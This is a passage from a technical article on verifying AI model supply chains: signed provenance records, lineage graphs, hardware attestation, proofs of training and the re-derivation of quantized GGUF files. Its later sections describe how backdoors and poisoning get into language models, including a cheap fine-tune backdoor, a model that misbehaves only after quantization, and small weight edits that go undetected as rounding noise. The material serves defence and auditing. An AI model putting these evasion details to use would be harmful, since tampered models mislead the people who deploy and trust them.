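| How the files could change | Partial remedy | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another container in the pod writes to the folder | Give every container except the downloader read-only access | The downloader's own software could be malicious |
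| A staff member runs commands inside the pod | Remove the `pods/exec` permission from ordinary accounts | Cluster administrators can restore it |
| The server restarts without a new check | Replace the whole pod after a crash | Recovery takes longer, and KServe may download the model again |
| Another pod writes to a shared storage volume | Allow only the publishing job to write, and never to a folder in use | Whoever controls the storage can still change the files |

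The last row matters most for the model validation operator, because it works on mounted volumes that several pods may share. The example in Sigstore's announcement doesn't mark the volume as read-only, so a team that copies it should add that setting.

Cached images have a similar gap. The 11.7-second start in the KServe study can't have included rehashing 140 GB, which would take at least 18 minutes on that disk. The node reused files that the container runtime had checked when it first downloaded them. This is reasonable if the operator trusts the node, as Kliukovkin assumes, but an intruder with full control of the node could change the cached copy.

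A system that caches verification results should store each one under the model's digest. If it stored an approval under `s3://models/llama/current/`, any files someone later put at that address would be treated as approved without being checked.

The model validation operator has a prototype mode in which an extra container repeats the check while the server runs. This could detect a changed file before the next restart, but each pass over a large model takes time and disk capacity that the server may need. The repeated checks also can't detect changes to weights already in memory. Hardware-protected loading can reduce that risk, because the hardware can measure the model as it loads and block other software on the machine from accessing it.

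## Record how each version was made

A release can pass every check described so far even if the operator knows nothing about the data and earlier models behind it. Somebody has to record that history as the model is being made. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a software company can in principle recover a lost build log by running the build again. But repeating a training run gives different weights, so the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of where a model came from.

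### Join the records by digest

Each team signs a record of its own step that includes the digests of its inputs and outputs. When an output digest in one record matches an input digest in another, a program can link the two records, so nobody has to draw the lineage graph by hand.

The company and the four-character digests in this example are made up. The company fine-tunes another developer's model on forum posts, then merges the result with a second outside model that is good at code. Merging combines the weights of two models, for example by averaging them, without further training.

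| Record | Step | Inputs | Output | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean the data | `forum-raw` (10ab) | `forum-clean` (22c7) | Data pipeline |
| 2 | Fine-tune | `base` (7d41), `forum-clean` (22c7) | `support` (9be0) | Training cluster |
| 3 | Merge | `support` (9be0), `code` (31fa) | `merged` (5c68) | Build service |
| 4 | Quantize | `merged` (5c68) | `merged-4bit` (e207) | Build service |
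| 5 | Deploy | `merged-4bit` (e207) | Website assistant | Deployment system |
| 6 | Deploy | `merged` (5c68) | Phone assistant | Deployment system |
| 7 | Deploy | `support` (9be0) | Email assistant | Deployment system |

Each record would also list the script, container image and settings for its step. A model's digest here is the root hash of its whole manifest, so editing the prompt template creates a new version in the graph even if the weights stay the same.

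The program that builds the graph first checks that each record's signature is valid and that the signer is allowed to sign records for that kind of step. Without the second check, anyone with a company login could sign a record that falsely links a model to harmless data. The program then creates a node for every digest and an edge from each input to each output.

Cesarano and Monperrus want the graph to include decisions too, such as the test score that a candidate model must reach before release. If a manager lowers that score, a different model may go into production even though nobody has changed the data or the training settings. In the example, the company would add a signed record of the tests it used to approve `merged`, with the digest of the policy it applied.

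### The fields of one record

The in-toto statement that carries an OMS signature can also carry a provenance record. Only the predicate changes. For build history, the usual predicate comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an OpenSSF framework for protecting software builds. Record 3, the merge, would look like this in version 1 of SLSA's provenance format:

| Field | Content for the merge |
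|---|---|
| `subject` | `merged`, with digest 5c68 |
| `predicateType` | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| `buildType` | The company's merge procedure, which defines the parameters below |
| `externalParameters` | Weighted average, 60% `support` and 40% `code`, 16-bit output |
| `internalParameters` | Machine type and other settings that the build service chose |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Digests of `support`, `code`, the merge script and the container image |
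| `builder` | The identity of the build service |
| `metadata` | Run number, start time and finish time |
| `byproducts` | Digest of the run's log |

The builder is the system that ran the step and attests to the rest of the record. Whoever requested the run chose the external parameters, so a verifier should compare them with what the company expects. For example, if an employee changed the mix to 5% `support` and 95% `code`, the record would still be accurate even though the merge was wrong.

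Resolved dependencies matter most for tracing, but even at its highest build level, SLSA requires only a best-effort list of them, while the external parameters must be complete. A missing library may not matter much in a software build record, but a fine-tuning record is nearly useless without its dataset. The company should therefore make the dataset an external parameter and reject any training record that lacks the dataset's digest.

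In-toto can also check a sequence of steps. A pipeline's owner signs a layout that states which steps must happen, in what order, and who may sign for each. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) suggests that such policies may suit the whole life of a model. In the example, a layout could require a test record between the merge and any deployment, so a model that skipped the tests would fail the check even if all its other records were valid.

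### Trace back from a deployment

An investigator who wants the history of the website assistant starts at record 5.

1. Record 5 shows that the assistant runs `merged-4bit` (e207).
2. Record 4 has e207 as its output and `merged` (5c68) as its input.
3. Record 3 has 5c68 as its output and two models as inputs, so the investigator has to follow both.
4. Record 2 leads from `support` (9be0) to `base` (7d41) and `forum-clean` (22c7), and record 1 leads from there to `forum-raw` (10ab).
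5. No record has `code` (31fa) or `base` (7d41) as its output. Both developers signed their releases but published no training history.

The trace therefore ends at one dataset the company knows and two models whose origins it can't check. The company should record those two origins in the graph as nodes marked "unknown". Many real traces would probably also end at models whose origins can't be checked, since most companies start from somebody else's model.

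### Trace forward from a withdrawn dataset

Suppose the forum's owner then withdraws permission to use the posts. The company searches for records that have 10ab as an input, then searches for records that have those records' outputs as inputs, and continues until it finds nothing new. This search finds `forum-clean`, `support`, `merged` and `merged-4bit`, and through them all three assistants. The email assistant is easy to overlook because it runs `support` directly and doesn't appear in the website assistant's history. Deployment records should also have start and end dates so that the search can find retired assistants.

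Missing records do more harm in a forward search than in a backward trace. If the company loses record 4, a backward trace from the website assistant stops at e207, a quantized model with no recorded parent, so the investigator can see that something is missing. A forward search from `forum-raw` stops at `merged` and returns only the phone and email assistants, with no sign that a third assistant exists.

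To search forward more safely, the company can list every running model and trace each one back. It can then treat any model with a gap in its history as possibly affected, though this will cause some false alarms.

### What LAION-5B would have needed

LAION-5B shows what can go wrong when a dataset has no forward links to the models trained on it. Developers used its five billion pairs of images and captions to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 validated instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could list all the models the observatory wanted withdrawn.

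A digest of the dataset would have shown only roughly which models were affected. LAION published links and captions instead of images, so two developers who downloaded the images a year apart could have trained on different sets. Many developers also filter a dataset before use. With only a record of the whole dataset, all their models would have counted as possibly affected, including any whose filters had removed all 1,008 images. To narrow the list, each developer would have needed digests of the individual images it trained on.

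Each later developer would also have had to publish a record, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that data licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits can discourage this. They propose signed statements that reveal only what is needed to answer a particular question. A developer could, for example, confirm that a model descends from a certain dataset without publishing the rest of its training data. They expect that regulators or contracts will have to make some of this compulsory. That seems right, since developers with embarrassing datasets have the most to lose by disclosing them and so are the least likely to volunteer.

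### Several parents in one record

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing formats can't represent this kind of history. They state that in-toto and SLSA model "single-parent, deterministic transformations", but a merged model has several parents and training gives a different result each time.

The specifications don't support this claim. SLSA's `resolvedDependencies` field is a list, so the merge record above can name both models. The original in-toto format also lets one step have any number of input and output files. Ordinary programs need multiple inputs because a build combines source files, a compiler and libraries, as Cesarano and Monperrus themselves describe. Neither format requires a step to be deterministic. SLSA records what a builder did, and a second run doesn't have to produce the same bytes.

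Their criticism about meaning is stronger, because SLSA's list has no standard way to show that one input was the base model, another the training data and a third just a library. A company can add its own labels and define its own build type for fine-tuning, but another company's software may not be able to interpret them. Two organizations could exchange valid records and still fail to join them into a useful graph. SLSA partly covers decisions. A verifier can record in a separate statement that an artifact passed a certain policy, but there is no standard form for recording, for example, that a checkpoint was chosen because it scored higher.

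The single-parent objection fits a newer proposal better. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) defines signed records for training data, weights, quantization, deployment and individual answers, each containing the hash of the one before. It is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. It is not an IETF standard, and "Standards Track" on its cover is only the status the author hopes for. The version of March 31, 2026 had an expiry date of October 2.

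In this draft, the record for a set of weights has one field for the training-data record and none for a base model, so it can't represent the fine-tuning in record 2 or the merge. Its digest also covers only the weights, so someone could change the tokenizer or prompt template without breaking the chain.

The draft is more useful on datasets. Under its scheme, the developer hashes each document separately, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree and signs the root. The developer can later prove that a particular document was in the training data without revealing the others. This would help in a case like LAION-5B, but only if the developer cooperates. The tree offers no comparable short proof that a document was absent, so an auditor who wanted to rule out 1,008 known images would need the full list of hashes.

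The draft overstates its case by promising an "unbroken chain" of evidence from training data to output. The sample record for a dataset includes the entries `all_licensed: true` and `documents_flagged: 0`. A signature on these entries shows who made the claims and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the licences exist or that the screening worked.

### AI bills of materials

Whereas a provenance record describes a single step, an AI bill of materials describes a finished system, mainly so that a buyer or operator can see what it contains. The two widely used formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have extensions for AI. CycloneDX has ML-BOM, and SPDX has an AI profile and a dataset profile.

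*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues) compares the CycloneDX and SPDX formats with its own scheme, in which producers sign separate, linked records for data, code, weights and configuration. It concludes that neither format can connect a dataset to the model trained on it in a way others can verify, and that SPDX treats datasets as plain external files.

This understates what the formats can do. SPDX 3.0 has a `trainedOn` relationship that links a model to its datasets, and others for ancestors and descendants. CycloneDX has a `pedigree` field for the components a model descends from, and another section for the steps of a workflow. Cesarano and Monperrus, who think AI inventories don't connect artifacts to one another, also underestimate the formats, though they may be right about how people fill them in.

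The more lasting point in *TAIBOM* is that a format can offer these fields without requiring anyone to complete, hash or sign them. Safronov and colleagues overstate their own scheme by listing data poisoning detection among its benefits. Comparing hashes reveals changes made to a dataset after it was signed, but not poisoning that happened earlier.

Two pieces of government guidance describe what an inventory should contain. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of minimum elements for AI in the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Linee guida G7 12 maggio 2026 trasparenza componenti sistemi di IA* (2026). The list has seven headings, with 13 elements for each model and 10 for each dataset, including digests, licences and where the data came from. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, says in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*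 (2026) that the elements are voluntary and that it expects the list to change as the technology does.

The G7 list is better for finding components than for tracing them. A model's ancestry goes in a general description, along with its capabilities and limitations, so one developer might give a digest there and another might write only "based on Llama". A separate element can state that one component is largely derived from another, but no element is specifically for stating which dataset trained which model. A reader can guess this when a system has only one model. For the merged model in the example, though, an inventory could list both parents and all known datasets without showing that the forum posts were used to train only one of the parents.

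The second document, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, comes from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner bodies and applies to all software, including AI. It isn't designed to record training history, because it defines a dependency as something another component needs to operate, and a model can run without its training data. It also lets an SBOM leave out files that aren't code. A company could follow this guidance and list every library on the server but not the training dataset, so an AI system needs the G7 elements as well.

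| Record | What it can express | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| in-toto with SLSA provenance | One step, with its builder, parameters and any number of inputs | The builder, from build level 2 up |
| CycloneDX ML-BOM | Contents of a system, model details, ancestors and workflow steps | Whoever writes it, if anyone |
| SPDX AI and dataset profiles | Contents, plus labelled links such as `trainedOn` | Whoever writes it, with a separate signing tool |
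| G7 Cybersecurity Working Group guidance | A checklist for AI inventories, with ancestry in a description | The inventory's author |
| CISA guidance | A checklist for all software, without training history | The inventory's author |
| Sharif's draft | A single chain from training data to answer | The developer and the service operator |

The person who signs an inventory may not have made the model. CISA's guidance distinguishes the document's author from the component's producer. A consultant could scan a downloaded model, list its files correctly and sign the result without knowing anything about its training. The signature would still be valid, so readers need to check who the author is and how that person could know each fact.

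CISA's best rule for this purpose is that if an author can't fill in a field, the inventory must state whether the information is unknown or withheld. Companies should apply the same rule to lineage graphs. In the example, the developer of `base` surely knows what data it used, so the company could ask for that information under a confidentiality agreement, but asking the developer of `code` again won't help if it never kept records.

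A company can use both kinds of record together. An in-toto attestation can carry a CycloneDX or SPDX file as its predicate, so the company can tie a signed inventory to the digest of the model it describes. The inventory would give a buyer a readable summary of the graph in the provenance records.

### Training moves trust to the attestor

A correctly formatted record can still be false. An outsider can't check a model by training it again and comparing digests, so a SLSA or in-toto record shows only that a particular builder claims to have followed a particular procedure. Cesarano and Monperrus argued in April 2026 that the frameworks therefore "relocate" the gap from the artifact to the party that attests to it, rather than closing it. An intruder who controls that party can sign a valid-looking history for a poisoned model.

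They go a little too far in calling training "inherently" non-reproducible. Common training libraries have deterministic settings, and a small run can often be repeated exactly on the same hardware with the same software. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled how each processor rounded its results and got identical weights even when they trained GPT-2 (117 million weights) on three different types of NVIDIA GPU.

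This doesn't yet make the method practical for large models, because an outside auditor would need the developer's data and about as much computing power as the original run, which for Apertus meant 4,096 GPUs. But exact repetition may be a realistic check for a fine-tune that takes a few hours on one machine, and developers who want outsiders to trust their fine-tunes should consider it.

SLSA's build levels measure how hard it is to forge a record.

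| Build level | Requirement | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A provenance record exists | Anyone may be able to forge or alter it |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A malicious build step might get hold of the signing key |
| 3 | The service isolates runs from one another and keeps the key away from the build steps | The service itself, or the data it receives, may be compromised |

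Level 3 would stop the kind of theft that hit LiteLLM, where a compromised scanner could read passwords meant for another step. It wouldn't stop an intruder who replaced `forum-clean` before the training service hashed it, because the record would correctly list the poisoned dataset.

The attestor also often works for the company that sells the model. The law firm Foley warns manufacturers that a vendor's own attestation may not be independent enough for litigation or a forensic investigation. It recommends contracts that grant audit rights and require updated records whenever the vendor retrains the model. If the vendor won't disclose something directly, a third party could review it or hold it in escrow.

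### Repeat what can be repeated

Re-deriving the output of a step reduces what an auditor has to take on trust. Cesarano and Monperrus name data preparation, file conversion and quantization as steps that could be re-derived, so the auditor would need to rely on attestations only for training.

| Step in the example | How an auditor can check it |
|---|---|
| Clean the data | Run the recorded script on `forum-raw` and compare with 22c7 |
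| Fine-tune | Rely on the training cluster's attestation |
| Merge | Average the two models again and compare with 5c68 |
| Quantize | Convert `merged` again and compare with e207 |

The merge isn't on their list, but a weighted average is simple arithmetic and should give the same result if the auditor uses the same software and precision. The next section covers the complications of repeating a quantization. All these checks need the original inputs, so the company has to keep `forum-raw` and every intermediate model, or at least be able to fetch them by digest.

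With this remedy, an auditor no longer has to take three of the four steps on trust, and it costs little compared with training. The auditor must still trust the fine-tune, the step where an attacker can do the most with the least effort. ProjectDiscovery planted its backdoor during a fine-tune that cost about $8. The auditor must also trust the makers of `base` and `code`, which were trained elsewhere.

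Cesarano and Monperrus mention two ways to strengthen the training step. One is to repeat the run and check whether the new model is statistically similar to the old one. This could catch a provider who skipped half the training, but probably not a careful backdoor, since ProjectDiscovery's small poisoned model stayed at least 99% accurate on normal requests. The other is to verify the run with hardware attestation.

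### Atlas

Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel Labs built Atlas, a hardware-based prototype for companies that rent computers for training and don't fully trust the owner. Atlas runs the training job inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor isolates from other software on the machine. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX, and connects to Kubeflow, a system for running training pipelines.

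1. A helper program beside the training job hashes every dataset and model that goes in, and asks a verification service whether each one matches its expected value.
2. The processor measures the protected environment, including its firmware and software, before the job starts.
3. When the job ends, the helper writes a record of the inputs, outputs, settings and measurements, and signs it with a key generated inside the protected environment.
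4. The record includes the hash of the earlier record for every verified input, so a model with two parents points to both histories.
5. A modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log stores the result.

To check a model, the verification service compares signatures and digests with the expected values, then examines the hardware measurements, then follows the chain back as far as its policy requires. The records use C2PA, a format originally meant to show where photos and videos came from.

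Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on the fine-tuning of BERT (an early language model) and a BGE reranker (which sorts search results by relevance). Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests, mostly because of the time spent writing the records. Verification time grew in proportion to the model's size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half. They describe these tests as preliminary. They also cite work in which protected environments added less than 10% overhead to fine-tuning Llama 2, which suggests that the 8% figure is plausible.

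Neither result is strong evidence of the overhead for a frontier model, because the tests used small models and, as Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge, extending hardware attestation to GPUs is still difficult. Their records also cover only what happened to the model after pretraining. In the prototype, the verification service runs inside the helper program for convenience. A real deployment should move it to a machine that the owner of the training computers doesn't control.

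Spoczynski and colleagues expect the log to reveal inputs that a producer tries to hide, and it can do so for anything that passes through a monitored pipeline. But a producer could still mix bad data into a dataset on a computer outside that pipeline, then submit the result to Atlas as a single, correctly hashed input.

### Proofs of training

Allen and colleagues describe verifiable computing, a method cryptographers are still developing, in which a computer produces a mathematical proof that it carried out a calculation correctly. The method needs no trusted builder or special processor, and checking the proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. For training, the proof shows that a certain set of weights came from a certain dataset and procedure, and it can do so without revealing the data or the weights.

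*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving how a model was trained. In a test on an image classifier with 10 million weights and 16 images per training step, producing the proof took 15 minutes per step. But the finished proof was only 1.63 MB, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds however many steps it covered.

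At that speed, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. The Llama release described earlier has 7,000 times as many weights as the classifier, and each of its training steps processes far more data. Faster methods may have appeared since 2024, but they would have to be several orders of magnitude faster than Kaizen to be practical for a large language model. Small models in sensitive uses, such as a classifier that screens medical images, are a more likely first application.

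Even a proof that took little compute to produce would not check the contents of the dataset. For record 2 in the example, it would show that `support` came from `base` and `forum-clean` through the stated procedure, but it would be just as valid if someone had poisoned `forum-clean` beforehand.

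## Check quantized, converted and undocumented copies

Most people who run models on their own computers download a copy that somebody else has quantized. The copy is usually a GGUF file, which contains the weights, tokenizer, prompt template and settings, and which programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama can run.

A signature on the original weights doesn't help users of a quantized copy, because quantization produces a new file that fails the signature check whether or not it has been backdoored. If the quantizer (the person who made the copy) signs the new file, that signature shows only who made it. To establish that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

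### How quantization stores a weight

The common 4-bit GGUF types divide the weights into small blocks. Each block has a scale, and each weight has a whole-number code. To recover a weight, the software multiplies its code by the scale and, in some types, adds an offset.

Suppose a block contains the weights 0.32 and 0.48. With a scale of 0.10, their codes are 3 and 5, which decode to 0.30 and 0.50. With a scale of 0.11, the codes are 3 and 4, which decode to 0.33 and 0.44. The software tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest total error, which in this example is the scale of 0.10.

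Many quantizers also supply an importance matrix, or imatrix. To make one, they run the original model on sample text and collect statistics on how much each weight matters. The software then gives priority to preserving the important weights. Anyone repeating the conversion therefore needs this file as well as the original weights, and has to run the search in the same way.

### No complete record in 198 repositories

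In October 2026, Liu and Tsai reported how many popular GGUF files an outsider could re-derive. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, dropped two that had no weight file, and examined one file from each of the other 198. To re-derive a file, an outsider would need the full-precision weights, the imatrix if there was one, the exact release of the quantization software, and details of the environment it was built in, such as the compiler and processor type.

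| What an outsider could find | Repositories (of 198) |
|---|---|
| Everything needed under the study's protocol | 0 |
| Full-precision weights and any imatrix | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must include the full-precision weights | 111 |
| The software release, named on the model's page | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting | 0 |

The zero in the first row was almost inevitable because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so it reflects a gap in the format more than carelessness by 198 publishers. The figure of 148 may be a little high because a fine-tuned model was counted if the parent model named on its page had public weights, even though those aren't the weights the publisher quantized.

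Even without a record, a verifier can try to re-derive a file by guessing the environment, repeating the conversion and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai showed that this works for at least three of the 198 files, but nobody has tried it on all of them.

### Seven matches out of eight

For their trial, Liu and Tsai chose four repositories from one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each offers the full-precision weights, the imatrix, and both a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, and its page names the llama.cpp release. They repeated all eight conversions and compared the results tensor by tensor. (A tensor is one of the several hundred arrays that make up a model's weights.)

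| File | Matching tensors, using only what the page names (x86) | With recipe and compiler setting (x86) | With recipe and compiler setting (arm64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | All | All |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | No full match | No full match |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
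| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | All | 334 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |

With the right recipe and setting, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and five matched on arm64, the type in Apple's recent computers.

The recipe is the precision of each tensor. The publisher's pages give only a preset name, such as "Q4_K_M", but the publisher kept some tensors in the Qwen3.5 models at higher precision than the preset specifies. A verifier can read the actual precisions from the finished file. Supplying them also raised the number of matching tensors in an IBM Granite model from 263 to all 363, and fixed the mismatches in all 23 quantized versions of the smallest Qwen model.

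The 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B file came from an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the machine's instruction set. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and settings without finding the one the publisher used. Two files nearly matched on arm64, and their differences are harmless. One tensor in each file has blocks containing only zeros, which the two processor types store as different codes that both mean zero. A digest comparison still fails because the bytes differ.

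These matches cover only the weights. The software writes the imatrix's location on the quantizer's computer into the file's metadata, which changes the digest of the whole file. A verifier should therefore compare the tensors and then check the metadata separately. The metadata check is important because it covers the prompt template.

### Why honest conversions differ

The compiler setting in the table controls floating-point contraction. Computers round the results of most calculations to a fixed number of digits. To compute a × b + c, a processor can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can do both operations in one instruction and round once. Compilers for arm64 usually generate the single instruction, but the llama.cpp builds that Liu and Tsai tested on x86 mostly didn't use it.

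With three significant digits, the result of 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 depends on when the processor rounds. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. The differences in quantization are far smaller, but they can decide which scale the software keeps for a block when two are almost equally good. A different scale then changes the codes in that block.

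Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four types on both kinds of processor. Three of the four results differed between processors with default settings, but all four matched once contraction was turned off. Repeating a conversion on the same machine always gave identical bytes, so the variation came from the build rather than chance.

Turning contraction off barely reduces quality. In a test on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is about as large as the measurement's uncertainty. The test covered one model, one quantization type and one collection of text, but the change is so small that a serious loss elsewhere seems unlikely. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

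The imatrix is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed a published one from the same model, text and software release. The structure matched, but none of its 186 entries had identical values. The typical difference was about 0.005%, and turning off contraction didn't remove it. An x86 and an arm64 processor also produced different values, so the publisher had presumably added up the numbers differently, perhaps on a GPU. Quantizing with the recomputed imatrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. Whoever quantizes a model therefore has to publish the imatrix itself, along with its digest.

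### Comparing files that don't match exactly

Without a record of the build environment, a verifier may get a file that differs slightly from the published one and not know why. The verifier could measure the differences and try to judge whether they look like rounding or tampering.

Liu and Tsai tested this approach. About 0.22% of the weights differed between two honest builds, most of them only slightly. Raising or lowering a random code by one step changed its weight about 20 times as much, so the two kinds of change usually look different.

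Choosing a threshold is difficult because some pairs of honest builds differ more than others, and a verifier who doesn't know which build the publisher used has to tolerate the largest honest difference. Calibrated on five pairs of builds, the test raised no false alarms and caught every randomly altered copy in which at least 0.2% of the weights had changed. Just below that level, about two million altered weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model could be mistaken for rounding. The Pillar Security and Fujitsu backdoor described earlier needed changes to only about 0.02% of the weights.

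The allowance would grow if the verifier had to tolerate more kinds of build, and it applies only to random edits. Liu and Tsai made a targeted edit that changed the model's next word on two test prompts, and none of their statistics detected it. They conclude that verifiers should re-derive the file exactly, because any changed bit gives a different digest. If several builds are plausible, the verifier can repeat the conversion with each one and accept the file only if it exactly matches one of the results.

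### Checking a random sample of blocks

To save work, a verifier could repeat the conversion for only some of the blocks. Suppose a file has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier checks k chosen at random. The attacker escapes detection only if all m altered blocks are among the N − k unchecked ones.

The chance that the verifier skips the first altered block is (N − k)/N. If so, the chance of skipping the second as well is (N − k − 1)/(N − 1), and so on for all m. Multiplying these gives the chance of missing every one:

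P(detection) = 1 − [(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − k − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)]

When m is much smaller than N − k, this probability is very close to 1 − (1 − k/N)^m. Liu and Tsai write the same probability with binomial coefficients, as 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k).

If 10 of 1,000,000 blocks are altered, the verifier has to check about 369,000 blocks for a 99% chance of detection. This comes from solving (1 − k/N)^10 = 0.01, where k is the number of blocks checked and N is the total. The tenth root of 0.01 is about 0.631, so k/N is about 0.369.

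| Altered blocks in 1,000,000 | Blocks to check for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 |
| 10 | 369,000 |
| 100 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 4,600 |

Checking a sample of blocks is a good way to catch crude tampering, but it is likely to miss a few careful edits, which are the greater danger. The verifier also has to choose which blocks to check after the quantizer has committed to the file, or the quantizer could alter only blocks that nobody will check.

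The savings are smaller than they appear in the table. To repeat the conversion of one block, the verifier needs the matching part of the original weights and some assurance that this part is genuine. An ordinary digest can only be checked against a whole file, so the verifier still has to download all of it, about 14 GB for a model with 7 billion weights. Liu and Tsai recommend repeating the whole conversion whenever possible.

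### What the quantizer should sign

Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion. The first five rows below follow their list, and the last row identifies the converted model.

| Entry in the manifest | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the full-precision weights | To start from the same original |
| Precision of each tensor | A preset name such as "Q4_K_M" may not describe the file |
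| Digest of the imatrix, with the file itself available | Recomputing it gives different values |
| Software release, compiler, processor type, instruction set and contraction setting | Each of these can change the output |
| Digests of the tokenizer, prompt template and other metadata | Someone could alter these and leave the weights alone |
| Digest of the quantized weights | To compare with the re-derived result |

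SLSA provenance can include all these entries but doesn't require them. Sharif's draft includes a digest of the quantization tool, which identifies the program but contains no instructions for building an equivalent one on another machine.

The first entry needs care because quantizers often make the full-precision GGUF file themselves from the developer's safetensors files. A dishonest quantizer could alter the weights at that stage and then quantize them correctly. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one model and reproduced the publisher's file bit for bit, so a verifier can sometimes trace a copy back to the files that the developer signed. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so the manifest should also name the converter's release.

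Most users won't repeat a conversion themselves. Under the proposal, independent rebuilders would do it and publish signed results in a transparency log, where users could look up a file before running it. A tool called ggufpacker already publishes similar results for the files it packages, which suggests the scheme is workable.

A company that has the signed original can avoid most of this by making its own quantized copy. It then needs to trust only its own machine and the quantization software, and it can record the six entries as it goes.

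### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Rebuilding a quantized file from the original can't reveal that the original is malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack on GGUF in which a model appears harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. The person who quantizes such a model may be honest. The developer's signature is valid, the manifest is accurate, and everyone who repeats the quantization gets the same harmful file.

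Liu and Tsai ran the published code for this attack on a small model and didn't get a working backdoor. They describe the run as preliminary, so it is weak evidence that the attack is difficult.

The practical defence is to test the quantized file itself, because safety tests of the original can miss the harmful behaviour completely. Ordinary faults are another reason to test it. Liu and Tsai cite a study of 327 GGUF files which found that some official builds had defects that produced no error message. If the conversion software caused a defect, anyone who rebuilt the file with the same release of that software would reproduce the defect exactly.

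Some defences change how the software rounds weights to disrupt this kind of backdoor. Using one creates a new quantized copy, which needs its own manifest and tests.

### Copies with no recorded parent

Re-derivation requires a known original, and many publishers don't name one. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement showing that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Publishers can leave the parent field empty or fill it in wrongly, and Hugging Face doesn't verify it.

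An investigator can often infer a model's origin from its weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have almost uncorrelated weights, even if their architectures are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights still closely resemble its parent's.

Cisco, the networking company, released an open-source tool for this in April 2026, the Model Provenance Kit. It first compares the two models' architecture settings. If these don't settle the question, it compares the weights with five signals:

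| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the lists of numbers that represent tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of those lists, which reflect how common each word was in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that barely change during fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
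| Weight-value cosine | A sample of the weights themselves |

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a match. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because unrelated models often share one, as StableLM and Pythia do. It can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four errors. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives the accuracy as 96.4%, with 98.1% precision (the share of reported matches that were correct) and 94.6% recall (the share of related pairs the kit found). The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy in the test.

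Those percentages imply three missed relatives and one false match. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers, but that explains only the missed relatives. A false match is the more serious error for someone accused of copying. At a rate of one in 56, a search through 150 base models would return two or three false matches. The real rate is probably lower, since Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs, but a match from a database search still needs checking.

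The first stage can also match unrelated models. According to Cisco, the kit can confidently classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical. But Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture and no weights in common, and Cisco warns that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. An investigator should compare the weights even when the first stage reports a match.

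### Quantized copies and merges

*modelDNA* describes a tool that works directly on quantized files. It samples weights at the same fixed positions in two models, so it can compare them without downloading either in full. For a model with 7 billion weights it reads 100 to 300 MB, which takes about two minutes. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

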